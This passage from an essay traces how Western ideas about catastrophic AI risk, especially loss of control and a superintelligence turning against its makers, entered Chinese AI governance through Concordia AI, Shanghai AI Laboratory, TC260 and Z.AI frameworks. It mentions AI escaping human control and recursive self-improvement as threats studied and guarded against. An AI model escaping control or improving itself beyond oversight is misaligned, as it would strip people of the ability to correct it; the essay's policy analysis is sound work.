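| The 2010 flash crash, as a case of software failing when its assumptions no longer hold | A Chinese study of the law on high-frequency trading |
| Brain-like computers as a route to AGI | Huang's own papers |

The article takes most of its reasoning about a superintelligent machine turning against its makers from Bostrom and Tegmark, although 14 of its 23 references are to Chinese authors or institutions. Without Bostrom and Tegmark, it would mainly concern opaque models and unreliable software.

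But Huang's interest in the subject was his own. His 2015 essay on the "superbrain" already described machines that improve themselves recursively, and ended with a line from Alan Turing that Huang had translated into classical Chinese, according to Logogram. In 2018 he was arguing with Zhou over whether to build such machines. Bostrom seems to have given him a more detailed account of what could go wrong with something he already wanted to build.

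The article has one definite link to Concordia: Tse helped translate it from Chinese into English after it was published, along with Duan Yawen, Kwan Yee Ng and two others. The translators used "security" for every 安全 to avoid guessing the sense each time. Tse had worked with BAAI, where Huang was a leading figure, so he could have recommended Bostrom's book to him. No evidence suggests that he did, and Huang hardly needed the recommendation, because a Chinese edition had been on sale since 2015.

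The translation complicates one piece of evidence about Chinese opinion. The warning from Peking University about an intelligence explosion, which Wasil and Durgin found when they searched for Chinese statements, almost certainly comes from this article. English readers who took it as an independent Chinese view were reading Bostrom's argument restated by Chinese scientists, possibly in a translation that Concordia's staff had helped make.

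### Bottom lines, common destiny and harmony

In its 2023 report, Concordia explained Chinese caution partly through "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a favourite phrase of Xi Jinping, who has described it as preparing for the worst while working for the best result. In practice, an official identifies the outcome that the country can't accept, makes sure it doesn't happen, and is otherwise fairly free to act. The comparison with the precautionary principle is reasonable, since under both, governments should think about disasters before they happen. The best-known version of that principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

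The precautionary principle supports acting before harm is proven, and in its stronger versions the developer has to show that a product is safe. Bottom-line thinking has no such rule about proof. An official who believed in it could agree with Concordia that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe and still want faster development for as long as the danger looked manageable. This difference changes the content of the imported idea, because it changes how much caution the same danger justifies.

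Official priorities fit the Chinese version better. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". One major state-affiliated think tank accepted the Western category of risk from losing control of AGI, but without the Western sense of urgency. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the think tank acknowledged the risk but made it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

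In Seoul, Tse recommended "red lines" for AI. The Chinese government has long used the phrase for limits such as the minimum area of farmland the country must keep, so a Chinese official could adopt red lines for AI without feeling that he was borrowing a foreign idea.

Xi's phrase "community of common destiny" (人类命运共同体) describes a world in which countries should cooperate because their fates are linked. Its official English version is now "a community with a shared future for mankind". Tse adapted it for the title of his 2019 slides, "Towards a global community of shared future in AGI". The phrase suits extinction risk well because every country would share that fate. But it changed only the wording of Tse's slides, not his case for cooperation.

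Official language is more prominent in the text that CnAISDA presented at its launch in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. It calls for "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. It then explains that the United Nations should be the central platform for governance and that the leading countries should help others build their capacity to manage AI. The text also calls for warnings about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Here the Chinese concepts added demands about who should govern AI and who should benefit from it, but did not replace the imported idea of catastrophic risk.

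However, the two versions of the text don't quite match. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese calls for early warning (预警) without mentioning thresholds. The difference is substantial because a threshold requires someone to decide in advance what to measure and how much is too much. In the association's name, "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues suggest may reflect the different audiences.

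Some Chinese writers depart further from the Western problem. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, the Xiamen University philosophers Wang and Ma look forward to a "harmonious society" (和谐社会) in which people and AI live together as two kinds of intelligent being, whereas the goal in the 2021 article is for AGI to be a passive servant. "Harmonious society" was a slogan of the previous Chinese leadership, but Wang and Ma argue for theirs with evolutionary theory, game theory and a functionalist account of the mind, on which consciousness doesn't depend on having a biological brain. This reasoning would be familiar in any Western philosophy department.

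### The framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory

The strongest support for the claim about Concordia is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it released with Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the framework works. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities throughout its development. If the model approaches a "yellow line", an early warning, they add protection and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", they may have to stop developing it or keep it from the public. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the suggested tests include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both created by American researchers.

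Leading Western AI companies had been publishing policies of this type since 2023. Zhang and colleagues thought the joint framework, which Concordia wrote with one partner, signalled a shift in China from moderating content to dealing with catastrophic risks. In this case, then, Concordia directly helped bring a Western framing into a Chinese document. Zhang and colleagues don't say which partner drafted which passages.

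The laboratory also brought ideas of its own. Its director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. The laboratory made this the basis of its safety programme. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it used the red and yellow lines to assess models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The February 2026 update, by Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and colleagues (2026), has only the laboratory's name on it, so its researchers probably kept using the method because they found it useful.

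Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, American and British universities, would take the adaptation further. The four phases of emergency management under Chinese law are prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. They argue that capability thresholds and prepared safeguards belong in the first two. They compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. They also want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory, which would turn a Western company's promise about its own conduct into a duty to the Chinese state.

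### Uptake without a known role for Concordia

CnAISDA also had a Western model, but Concordia is not known to have helped create it. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at Bletchley. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Tegmark's comments led several Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese equivalent. The next month the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of establishing a system to supervise AI safety/security. The people who then built the association included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. They had their own foreign contacts and far better access to the government than Concordia did, so if the idea was imported, it came mainly through them.

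The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance is a similar case. In May 2024 companies at the Seoul summit promised to set risk thresholds for their models, and 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments under the alliance that December. Singer and colleagues call these a domestic version of the Seoul promises. The signatories agreed to test models before release and to attack them to find weaknesses. According to Zhang and colleagues, a revised version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. Concordia had a seat on the alliance's safety committee and could have suggested some of this, but neither paper credits it with any of the wording.

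Loss of control has become standard official language. The main texts come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not law. The second version, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw this version as a sign of growing concern about the danger. But it also uses the term in another sense, as one passage warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of weapons, which is a risk from people rather than from AI that disobeys them.

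The evidence is clearer in the third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. A few lines later, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The worry closely resembles one in the 2021 article, and the priority is the Party's. This combination is roughly what one would expect from bottom-line thinking.

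Nothing public connects Concordia with those passages. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that drafted the third version, a cyberspace research academy and a technical centre of the regulator, but not the other institutes and companies involved. Concordia could be among them. But the idea had a more direct route to the leadership, because officials could ask Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that he warned at the conference about losing control of AI through recursive self-improvement.

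Even Zheng's influence is only inferred. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judges that many academic discussions of AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking", and that the regulator maintains its own influence through TC260. If that is right, a small social enterprise would have had even less effect on official texts than the professors. Officials may also have reacted to the AI systems, which could do far more in 2026 than in 2023.

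### The framework with Z.AI

Concordia's influence is easiest to see in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), which covers models that anyone can download and alter. Five of its eight contributors worked for Concordia and three for Z.AI, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu. It adapts the second version of Concordia's framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of that version's safeguards assume that a developer can check who is using a model, filter its answers or withdraw it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

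Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to judge a model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after removing its safety training. They weigh society's capacity to cope against what the model could be made to do, where people will run it and who might misuse it. The same model might be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences but not in one without them. Under their proposal, developers would fully release models that are broadly safe, restrict or phase the release of riskier ones, and withhold any that cross a red line until a new evaluation.

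Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks, though a carrier of Western priorities might have been expected to put it first. They found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes loss of control a greater risk than it is with closed models, but they keep the earlier framework's red lines on it. They concentrate on misuse and accidents, and describe the benefits of openness at length, including the spread of power beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs". Z.AI releases open-weight models, so it had a commercial reason to like that passage. Tse and colleagues also draw on both Chinese and international sources, citing TC260 on the duties of open-source developers, a United Nations scientific panel, and the international safety report to which Ng contributed.

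One recommendation does go back to Tse's earliest work on AI. In 2019 he wanted laboratories to discuss when to hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The 2026 framework recommends staged release and uses Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as its example. The company let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI had begun this release by September, two months before the framework came out. Concordia may have advised the company on it or only written up what the company had decided.
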